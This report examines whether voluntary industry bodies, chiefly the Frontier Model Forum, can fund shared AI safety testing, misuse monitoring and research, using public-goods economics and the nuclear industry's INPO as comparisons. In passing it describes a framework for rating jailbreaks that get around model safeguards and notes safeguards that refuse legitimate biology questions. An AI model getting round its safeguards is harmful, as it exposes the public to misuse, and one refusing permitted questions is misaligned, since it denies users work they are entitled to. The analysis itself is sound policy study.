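# Can voluntary industry bodies supply AI safety evaluation, monitoring and research as public goods?

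## The industry bodies and the three things they are asked to supply

Frontier developers are companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. After release, they watch for people who misuse the model or get around its safeguards. They also fund safety research. Each company does most of this work alone, although much of it would serve all of them, and the public, if they did it once and shared the results. Since 2023, several of the largest have tried to do this through an industry body, an organisation that companies in the same industry set up, fund and govern to do shared work.

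When a company pays for shared safety work, its competitors benefit even if they pay nothing, so each company has a reason to leave the cost to the others.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the text that the four companies issued jointly, they set out plans for safety research, for best practices and for ways to share information about risks. They also wanted to support AI applications against problems such as climate change and cancer, an aim that has since dropped out. The Frontier Model Forum now gives itself three mandates:

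- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security
- to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security
- to facilitate the sharing of information among government, academia, civil society and industry

The Frontier Model Forum's main concern is large-scale danger to the public, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four workstreams: biology, cyber, the security of AI systems themselves, and the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Many other complaints about AI, such as those about biased hiring tools and copyright, are outside its programme.

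The FMF is legally a trade body, registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax. Unlike a charity, which must serve the public, such a body may serve its members' common interests. The FMF says that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. Chris Meserole, its executive director since October 2023, repeated this to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he promised not to advocate specific policy measures. He nevertheless advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law permits. This is some way short of lobbying for a bill, but it is still policy advice from a body whose members have a stake in the outcome.

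The FMF's members fund it through their fees and control it through their representatives, who make up its board. Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of US non-profits, has a copy of the FMF's first tax return, for July 2023 to June 2024. In that year the FMF took in $2.0 million in membership dues and spent $1.03 million, including about $400,000 on pay and $200,000 on legal fees. Each voting member could appoint one director. The directors from the companies received no pay from the FMF and each worked about an hour a week. They included Anna Makanju, who had spoken for OpenAI at the launch as its vice president of global affairs, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. No independent accountant audited the accounts. The sums are a poor guide to the present budget because this was a start-up year, in which Meserole had no staff until March 2024. The members'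 control of the board appears unchanged, since the FMF still describes the board in the same way.

Outsiders were also supposed to have a voice. In 2023 the founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, with people of varied backgrounds, to help guide strategy. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was still promising a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. Its current description of its governance includes no such board. The FMF has also dropped the word "independent" from its second mandate, which in 2024 was to advance "independent research" as well as the science of safety. The change of wording may mean little, but the missing board matters more because it leaves the member companies as the only parties with a formal place in the FMF's published governance.

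Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, according to its *Publications* list. That brought the membership to six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an FMF briefing paper from May, lists the same six members, as does Meserole's testimony three weeks later. There have been no reports since of a company joining or leaving. When the FMF announced a new rating framework in November 2026, executives from every member except Meta praised it in the announcement, but that is hardly evidence that Meta has left.

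The best-known American developer outside the FMF is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is Mistral, the French developer. In July 2026 TechCentral, a South African technology news site, described xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the FMF, which is true only if one leaves out China. The same article names two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, that are closing in on frontier-class capabilities.

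Some of these non-members may count as frontier developers under the FMF's own definition. For membership, the FMF defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a laboratory less than a year behind the leaders can meet that standard. However, capability is only one of the FMF's admission criteria, and a company that meets them all can still choose not to join.

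### Neighbouring bodies

Three other organisations do related work, and it is easy to confuse them with the FMF.

The Partnership on AI is older and broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched it in 2016 as a charity rather than a trade body. Companies and philanthropic foundations fund it, and its board includes people from companies, universities and civil society groups.

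MLCommons is an engineering consortium of companies and universities. It grew out of a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and now also publishes tests of how safely chatbots respond. Members' dues support it, and its directors come largely from member companies. In 2023 the founders of the FMF said they hoped to support both MLCommons and the Partnership on AI.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set up the US government's AI safety consortium in February 2024 to bring companies, universities and other groups into the agency's work on measuring AI safety. The agency controls the consortium and runs it with public money, while the participants contribute expertise. The FMF, an industry body, joined as a founding member.

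Companies are still forming new industry bodies. In July 2026 a group of technology companies formed one, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). For now the FMF matters most here, because its members build many of the most capable models and it has taken on all three tasks of evaluation, monitoring and research.

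### Who can be shut out

Economists sort shared goods by two properties: whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether anyone can be kept from using them. Suppose some residents of a private road pay for a street lamp. The lamp is a public good because one walker's use of the light leaves no less for the next, and nobody can be kept from using it. A neighbour who refused to pay but walks home by its light is a free rider. Now suppose the same residents lay out a garden behind a locked gate and give keys only to those who share the cost. The garden is a club good because they can all enjoy it together, at least until it gets crowded, but can keep the neighbour out. The neighbour therefore has a reason to contribute to the garden that didn't exist for the lamp.

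Evaluation, monitoring and research each include some goods that are public and some that are not. Whether a good is public usually depends on whether the people who did the work publish it.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A published benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, is a public good because any developer in any country can run it, and one company's use does not limit another's. But if the questions and answers end up in the text that companies use to train their models, a high score may show only that a model has seen the test before. Test-makers therefore keep some questions secret. A secret set of questions shared within a group of companies is a club good.

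The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework of November 2026 is a public good, like a street lamp. It rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak in four categories: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scheme to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anyone may use the framework, so xAI or DeepSeek could adopt it without paying dues. Anyone may also comment on it until 21 December 2026.

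The FMF would presumably be glad for others to use the scale for rating jailbreaks, because a common scale lets organisations compare their findings and becomes more useful as more of them use it. Free riders are a problem only before the scale exists, when somebody has to pay for writing and testing it. Even with a public scale, a company can rate the jailbreaks of its own model and keep the scores private.

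Monitoring means watching for threats, weaknesses and misuse, and passing on warnings about them. These warnings can typically be shared with some firms and withheld from others. For example, a company that finds a new way around its safeguards, and suspects it would work on other companies' models, can warn a few trusted firms in confidence and tell no one else. The FMF's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange such information, and in May 2026 the exchange was still limited to the six of them.

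The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) shares warnings about flaws in AI models only with its members. This restriction gives companies a selective benefit, an advantage that only contributors receive, and so a reason to belong. It also keeps working attacks away from people who would use them. However, a nonmember's model may have the same flaw, and its developer gets no warning. When a member fixes a flaw after a warning, the benefit goes partly to people who have paid no fee but whom an attacker would otherwise have harmed. The FMF says it is working to bring in other frontier companies and to explore suitable ways of sharing with governments.

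Published research is a public good too, but the company that does it often gains an advantage. It has the results before its competitors read them, employs the people who know how to make the method work, and may already use the method in a product. This can give it a lead of some months, and a company might pay for the research for that lead alone. Most of the FMF's own papers, which anyone can read, offer no such lead. By the end of July 2026, the FMF had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports.

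Goods can also move from one class to the other. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs both a public website and a private channel. What members learn in private can later shape what the public reads, and the FMF reports that its confidential exchange has helped to develop practical resources against misuse. Someone at the member companies has to decide what becomes public and when.

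### What it means to supply a good reliably

Industry bodies supply some safety goods, and the FMF is a clear example. It is harder to show that they can do so reliably, which here means passing four tests.

The first question is whether there is enough of the good, judged against the risk rather than by the number of documents. Twenty-three papers are not enough if developers still lack a sound test for a capability that could kill large numbers of people, and one good test in general use might be worth more than all of them.

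The supply also has to continue when it conflicts with members' commercial interests. Companies of this size can fund the work more easily than they can accept a test result that would delay a launch, or a candid warning that would reveal a flaw in their most important product to competitors. Good conduct in the absence of such conflicts is weak evidence of what members will do when they arise.

Evaluation, monitoring and research also have to cover the developers that create the risk, whether or not they are members. Public goods have an advantage over club goods here, because xAI and Zhipu AI can use a published benchmark as freely as Google can, while nonmembers may not have access to a club good. But access does not oblige any developer to run the test or act on a bad result.

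Finally, outsiders such as governments, researchers and journalists must be able to check whether the work took place and had the effect that members claim. The FMF reported in its May 2026 briefing that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. The claim may well be true, but a reader cannot verify it from the briefing. There are some good reasons to withhold the details, since describing a repair may reveal the attack.

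The tests conflict. Confidentiality helps to keep companies contributing when candour could hurt them, because they can share a weakness without making it public, but it also keeps the warning from nonmembers and the evidence from outsiders. Publication informs both groups, but it exposes the weakness and removes one of the main reasons to pay.

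## Economic theory: when rivals will pay for a shared good

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interested members of a large group will not pay for something they all want unless someone forces them to or gives them a separate reward for paying. He gave the example of the state, whose citizens want courts and an army. Many of them are patriots, but no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions. If Olson is right, companies with a common interest in safety will not necessarily pay for it together.

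Olson's large group is one in which nobody notices whether a particular member pays. Frontier developers are a small group, and he was less pessimistic about those. One member of a small group may gain so much from the good that it is willing to pay for all of it. Even if no member gains that much, each may contribute enough for the others to notice when it stops paying. Its departure raises the cost for the rest, who may then stop paying too, and a member that foresees this may keep paying. Olson thought it was impossible to predict from theory, in general, whether such a group would provide the good, but a simple example shows what the outcome depends on.

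### Six developers and one test programme

Suppose that six developers would each gain $20 million from a shared test programme that costs $60 million. Those who join split the cost equally and publish the results, so any developer can use them.

If all six firms join, each pays 10 and is 10 better off. But a firm that leaves is 20 better off, because the other five carry on and it still gets the results. Those five pay 12 each and are still 8 better off. A second firm can leave for the same reason.

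With four members, each pays 15 and nets 5. If one left, the other three would each have to pay 20 for a gain of 20. They would only break even, so they would stop paying, and the firm that left would lose its net gain of 5. All four therefore stay. Neither of the two firms outside has a reason to join, since joining would cut its net gain from 20 to 8.

| Members | Each member pays | Each member nets | A member that leaves nets |
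|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The stable result is four members and two free riders. This is unfair to the four, but the programme still runs in full, and the six firms together are 60 better off, the same as if all of them had paid.

The waste appears when the programme can be expanded. Suppose an extra set of tests would cost 30 and be worth 6 to each of the six developers, or 36 in total. The group should buy it, but the four members would gain only 24, so they won't pay for it. Olson expected small groups to underspend in this way. A firm that receives a sixth of the benefit and acts alone stops spending when another dollar would still bring the group six dollars. These figures leave out the public's gain, so the shortfall is even larger when measured against the risk.

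Getting started is another difficulty. Any four of the six firms could form the group, but every firm would rather be one of the two left out, and the programme may not start while each waits for the others to commit. The firms could try to prevent this by agreeing that the programme will run only if all six pay. Olson noted that such agreements give every firm a veto, and so a reason to hold out for better terms. The threat to cancel is also hard to believe, because if one firm refused, the other five would each have to give up 8 to punish it.

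### A larger stake or a separate reward

Olson argued that one member will pay for the whole good if its share of the group's total gain is larger than the cost divided by that total gain. In the example, each firm has a sixth of the gain and the cost is half of it (60 out of 120), so no firm acts alone. If one developer instead gained 70, perhaps because it had far more users than the others, it would pay the full 60 and still be 10 ahead, and the other five would get the results for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

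This gets the programme funded but makes it dependent on one firm. The programme lasts as long as that firm's stake does, and the firm will choose tests that suit its own products. If the large developer's stake is somewhat smaller, it matters how the firms divide the bill. A large developer that gains 45 will not pay 60 alone, but it and one ordinary member together gain 65. An equal split would cost the ordinary member 30 for a gain of 20, so it would refuse. If they divide the cost in proportion to their gains, they pay about 41.5 and 18.5, and both are slightly better off.

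The other way to hold a group together is a selective benefit. Suppose that while the programme runs, its members also receive confidential warnings worth 12 to each, at no extra cost. With all six paying, each member is 22 better off, compared with 20 if it left, so it stays. Any such benefit worth more than 10 is enough to keep all six in.

A small selective benefit can backfire. If the warnings are worth only 5, each member of a group of three comes out 5 ahead instead of just breaking even, so the three would carry on. A fourth member can then leave without ending the programme, and the stable group shrinks from four to three. In general, anything that makes the remaining members keener to continue also makes it safer for another member to leave, so a reward for members has to be large enough to outweigh that effect.

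### How large a club should be

Members could also keep the test results to themselves, which would turn the programme into a club good. A firm outside would then get nothing, and all six would join because each nets 10 inside. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share such a good. One of his examples was a swimming pool that nobody would buy alone. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but also makes the pool more crowded. The club is the best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from the extra crowding. A purely public good doesn't get crowded, so more members are always better.

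A published benchmark is close to that extreme. A confidential warning about a working attack is different, because each company that receives it adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose a seventh developer wants to join the six. Its share of the cost would save each existing member about 1.4. If the members think the added risk of a leak would cost each of them 1.5, they will turn it away, even though the newcomer would gain 20. They might let it in if it paid a little more than an equal share. No one in that bargain represents the newcomer's users, who may be the people most exposed to the attack.

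Excluding nonmembers doesn't stop a member from taking more than it gives. Olson pointed out that the same good can be public for one group and private for another. A parade, for example, is free to people whose windows overlook the street, while others need a ticket to the stand. Confidential warnings are likewise a public good among the firms that receive them, so a developer can pay its dues, read everything its rivals send and keep quiet about the flaws in its own model. To make members share, the body also needs something like a rule that they must contribute in order to receive.

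### The sum, the weakest and the best

The example treats safety as something firms buy together, with each firm's money counting equally. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can combine in other ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates three cases with city walls. Protection depends on the sum of the builders' efforts if all their work adds to a wall's strength, on the weakest effort if the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, and on the best effort if there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, expressed the weakest-effort case as X = min(x₁, x₂, …), where X is the protection everyone gets and each x is one member's contribution.

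These differences change who contributes. In Varian's model, each party weighs the value of a reliable system against the cost of its own effort. When reliability depends on total effort or on the single best effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. When it depends on the weakest effort, free riding is pointless because a party that does less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. But no party gains by doing more than the least willing one, so that party sets the level for all.

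Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments in which people contributed in turn. As they expected, free riding was lowest in the weakest-link case and highest in the best-shot case. Such experiments show that people respond to the way efforts combine, but they are weaker evidence of how companies with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

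Incident reports, which formally notify an authority of a harmful or dangerous event, most resemble a sum, because each one adds to what the authority knows and patterns emerge only when there are many. The comparison is inexact, though. The hundredth report of a familiar trick adds almost nothing, while a single report of a new kind of attack may be worth more than all the others. Also, one party's effort can replace another's in Varian's model, but a company may be the only one that knows what went wrong with its own AI model, in which case a rival can't file the report for it.

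Evaluation coverage is closer to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model that its developer failed to test or protect properly. Thorough testing by five companies does not help much against that person if a sixth does none. The weakest-link case is not an exact fit, because the five companies' testing still reduces the harm their own models might do, and a poorly tested model adds little danger if it isn't capable enough to be useful.

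To the extent that safety depends on the developer with the weakest testing, a body such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a problem, because that developer may not be a member. Varian shows that when the parties value safety equally but face different costs, the private outcome depends on the highest cost among them, while the best outcome for the group depends on the average. Stronger developers can therefore benefit from making testing cheaper for the weakest one, for example by giving away good tests. Reserving tests for members as a reward for joining would not lower that developer's costs if it is outside the body.

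Research resembles the best-shot case. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, nobody needs to find it again. The theory predicts the most free riding in this case, but it is also efficient for only one party to do the work, so an industry body can help by deciding who should try and splitting the cost. The fit is imperfect, because researchers build on partial results, which makes research more like a good whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Nobody knows beforehand which laboratory will succeed, so several attempts may be worth paying for. A company also needs skilled people of its own to apply what another has discovered.

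### Shared reputation and the threat of regulation

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. If the public cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, a disaster at one will lose customers and goodwill for all of them. Each firm's care then benefits its rivals too, and the industry's good reputation is a public good for its members.

Suppose that a serious accident at any one of the six developers would cost each of them 100, and that one firm can lower its chance of an accident by five percentage points with a precaution that costs 10. The precaution would reduce each developer's expected loss by 5, or 30 in total, but the firm won't spend 10 to save itself 5. The other five have good reason to help pay for the precaution or to insist on it. This gives companies a motive to inspect one another, as US nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations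 (INPO). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees the same problem among frontier developers, who would all suffer from an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

The argument fails if customers blame only the developer responsible and move to its competitors, because a rival's accident is then good for business and the motive to prevent it disappears. Shared reputation also gives developers more reason to prevent visible accidents than to disclose hidden ones, since they all have some interest in keeping one company's bad news quiet when it hurts them all.

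Companies may also regulate themselves to head off stricter government rules, if they expect legislation to cost them more than a voluntary programme. But avoiding legislation is itself a public good for the industry, because firms that contribute nothing avoid it too.

In the example of the six developers, the effect of a threat to regulate depends heavily on its form. Suppose new rules would cost each firm 15, and the government will hold off if the test programme exists. The programme is then worth 35 to each firm instead of 20. Two firms would be willing to pay for it between them, at 30 each, so the other four can leave. The threat makes the programme more secure but reduces the stable group from four firms to two. Suppose instead that the government will act unless all six take part. A firm that leaves still gets the test results, worth 20, but triggers the new rules, which cost it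 15, so it ends up with 5. It would get 10 by staying, so all six stay.

A threat therefore increases participation most when a company cannot escape it by relying on others. A law that exempted members of an approved body would have a similar effect, because the exemption would be a selective benefit. In either case, companies have reason to do just enough to satisfy the government, which may be less than the danger requires. They also have reason to stop once they no longer believe the government will act.

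### Racing for the market and discounting disaster

So far the developers have only had to pay for tests. Acting on the results can cost them far more, and their rivalry then matters. In Olson's account, a lobby that wants a tax cut welcomes new members, because another beneficiary doesn't reduce what the others get. But companies that restrict their output to keep prices high need nearly everyone to take part, because a single firm that refuses can expand and take their sales. Each firm can therefore demand a high price for its consent.

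Paying for a shared test is like joining the lobby, but holding back a product that fails the test is more like restricting output, because a developer that launches anyway may take customers from those that waited. An industry body that is good at sharing the cost of tests may therefore be unable to get any developer to delay a launch.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies have some reason to make their systems safe even without cooperation, because customers, courts and regulators can punish them for harm, but that competition weakens this reason. If the first company to market gets the largest reward, each can improve its chances by spending less time on safety, and its rivals then have to do the same to keep up. They may all end up in much the same place in the race as before, but with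 more dangerous products.

Their model has two developers, each of which chooses whether to develop responsibly. Suppose that each gets 8 if both do so and 4 if neither does. If only one cuts corners, it gets 10 and its careful rival gets 0. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the other firm does, so even complete trust between them would not help. If lawsuits or lost customers reduce the reward for cutting corners alone from 10 to 6, responsible development becomes the better choice for a firm that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a careful firm that falls behind can still get 2, that threshold drops to one-half.

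Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more confidence that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting such a firm, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. An industry body can do most about the first, by letting developers see what their rivals are doing. It has little control over the reward for launching early, and as the example shows, trust does little to encourage cooperation when that reward is too large.

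Askell and colleagues assumed that developers are in a race. They acknowledged that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes, but said they were analysing the more pessimistic scenarios. They also treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they did not believe this. Developers also interact repeatedly, so they can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. For these three reasons, the simple model may make cooperation look harder than it is.

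Trout applies similar reasoning to insurance. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the work. He argues that frontier developers spend too little on safety research because it has large upfront costs and considerable spillovers (benefits to firms that did not pay). If a new safety method costs one developer 30 and is worth 20 to each of the six developers that use it, it is worth 120 to the industry but still loses money for its inventor. Trout adds that the race for market share, which he calls existential, skews what companies choose to research. A company may win customers this year by spending on a more capable model, but not by spending on a method that rivals can copy.

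Trout also worries about rare catastrophes. Ordinary faults in a product bring complaints, cancelled contracts and lawsuits, so companies learn to avoid them. Companies can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened, and many of its victims might be people who never used the product. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups. A company's losses are also limited, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more than it could pay, as Askell and colleagues noted.

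Cooperation among companies does not correct this kind of error. If each of the six developers believed the test programme was worth 8 to it, when it was worth 20, together they would value it at 48. They would decline to spend 60 on it even if all were willing to pay their share. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, which would bring in an outside party with its own money at stake.

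### Safety work that customers will pay for

A good deal of safety work also makes a better product, which is a strong reply to much of this argument. Businesses want a model that follows instructions, does not invent facts and does not leak their data. A developer that achieves this can charge more, so it will pay for the research whether or not its rivals learn from it. In the example, if the test programme brought one developer 50 in extra sales on top of its gain of 20, that developer would run the programme alone and no consortium would be needed.

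Trout accepts a version of this point. He finds that insurers have less to correct in small risks and product accidents, because the market already gives companies a reason to take care. Heavy spending on safety by developers is therefore poor evidence that they have overcome the free-rider problem, since they may be funding only the work that benefits them enough to cover its cost. An industry body likewise adds little when it publishes work that a member would have done and released anyway.

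The reply is weaker where customers cannot judge how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers could judge this for complex AI systems, and buyers who can't will not pay extra for safety. The reply fails where the danger is to somebody other than the buyer. For example, Askell and colleagues note that a customer might buy facial recognition to suppress political speech. A company may not recover the cost of safeguards against such use, which is partly why Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology. Safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon have the same problem. The user they are meant to stop does not want them, and other customers may notice them only when the model refuses a legitimate question about biology.

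## Case histories: nuclear power and aviation

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects nuclear plants, grades them and passes on what it learns. Membership is voluntary, yet by INPO's own account every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously. An AI body with that record would include every major developer, at least within one country.

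Before the accident, the utilities kept to themselves. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of how the industry changed, quotes officials who remembered each utility as an "independent barony". Few of the utilities were commercial rivals, because most had a monopoly in their own territory. After the accident, they realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulators against them all, which is why Rees calls them hostages of each other.

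In 1975 Congress required every nuclear operator in the country to contribute if an accident caused more damage than ordinary insurance would cover. Although this gave operators a financial stake in one another's accidents, Trout points out that they set up no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. They paid only after an accident had happened, so another operator's carelessness cost them nothing from year to year.

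### How INPO works

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives one of the fullest public descriptions of INPO. The commission wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection takes five or six weeks and a team of about twenty. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks at the plant, where they look at maintenance, engineering and training and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Writing the report takes another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president may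 take one more. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to get into the habit of ticking boxes.

The plant's managers then state in writing what they will do about each problem. INPO posts any lessons for the rest of the industry on a private website, without naming the plant. It shows the assessment itself only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers.

INPO also grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At the conference dinner, with other guests present, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

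One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives may also lend the struggling plant some of their staff.

An INPO member can't easily learn from the others while hiding its own faults, because twenty people with the relevant expertise come and look.

Between inspections, INPO monitors plants through their operating data. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, says that all of its plants began reporting the same data about three years earlier, so a plant can now compare itself with any other. INPO sorts plants into four groups by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the group that needs the least, and INPO wants 90% in that group by 2030.

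INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, and utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took in $2 million in its start-up year. The FMF did not have power stations to inspect, but the difference gives some idea of what it costs to check on members instead of relying on what they report. INPO also matches industry salaries so that it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

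### What stands behind the voluntary form

A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. Plant owners insure against damage to the plant, the cost of decontamination and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its customers. NEIL requires them to be active members of INPO. An owner that leaves must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. According to the oil spill commission, no owner had ever tried this, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the cover of one that did. NEIL may also look at INPO's grades, and it charges highly rated plants less.

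Insurance is therefore a very large selective benefit of INPO membership. Plant owners must carry property insurance under federal rules, so membership is voluntary mainly in the sense that no law requires it.

INPO's second source of support is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence or order it to shut down. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes, and checks the accreditation process every year. A five-member panel decides each renewal of accreditation, and three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

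*Industry Self-Regulation* (Gunningham and Rees, 1997) argued that economists had largely ignored this kind of control because they study individuals more than groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed it too early. Gunningham and Rees stressed "industrial morality", but they also included roles for outside pressure and the state. Trout cites them for the view that such a system needs a standing threat of stricter regulation to last. The best-known case in INPO's history suggests that they were right to include both.

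### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a letter recounting the history of the plant's troubles. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. The company's managers were defensive, the plant kept running, and after the next inspection the grade improved to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

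The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They first told the company's managers, who did not solve the problem, and then went to the NRC. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but according to Pate's letter, it was the engineers who blew the whistle.

INPO had more influence on what happened next. The company blamed the operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan that left its head office largely unchanged. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that any improvement under this plan was unlikely to last. INPO inspected the plant again in September and again gave it the lowest grade. In December INPO had to argue for access to the company's internal investigation, in which witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators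 had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

In his letter Pate blamed the company's senior managers, none of whom appeared to have been held to account, although the plant manager and many of the operators had lost their posts. INPO also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety in Pennsylvania. Several other executives lost their jobs. The NRC later recorded that it took "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organisations to get a full response from the company, which included new managers. In September 1988 the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

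INPO openly asked the company to give the letter to the NRC, although Trout, citing Rees, describes INPO as having leaked damaging information to the agency. The letter was still a threat, and an industry body could not have made that threat without a regulator to receive the letter.

More than three years passed between INPO's first warning and Austin's resignation. For most of that time the company's peers knew the plant was bad, but their disapproval did not change the company's management. Peach Bottom ran for months in 1986 with a grade of 5, although the oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that this grade triggers a shutdown. INPO secured the changes it wanted only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it.

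### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. The oil spill commission reported that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that a measure of collective radiation had fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped". Rees's publisher calls the success of the industry's self-regulation surprising.

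These are before-and-after comparisons of the same industry. Every utility joined INPO, so there is no group of American plants outside it to compare with the rest. Over the same years, the NRC changed its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. They also had a commercial reason to improve. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

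The absence of another Three Mile Island is weaker evidence still, because such accidents are rare. If the country would have had one every fifty years on average without INPO, it would still have had about a 40% chance of avoiding one from 1979 to 2026.

Khan's (1998) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, used a computer simulation of the flow of information between INPO and the industry, linked to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the simulation. The thesis gives a plausible account of how plants could gain by learning from one another's mistakes. But the simulation's results depend on Khan's assumptions about how well plants learn, so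 they cannot show how much of the real improvement was due to INPO.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily judge these criticisms because INPO keeps its grades secret. Trout gives an example of how a shared reputation can discourage openness. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

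### The newcomers of 2026

Developers of new reactors are now testing INPO's record of complete membership. Under a pilot programme, the US Department of Energy authorises new types of reactor itself, so their developers can begin without a commercial licence from the NRC. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. That programme covers firms that design and sell reactors or parts, and is separate from membership as a plant operator.

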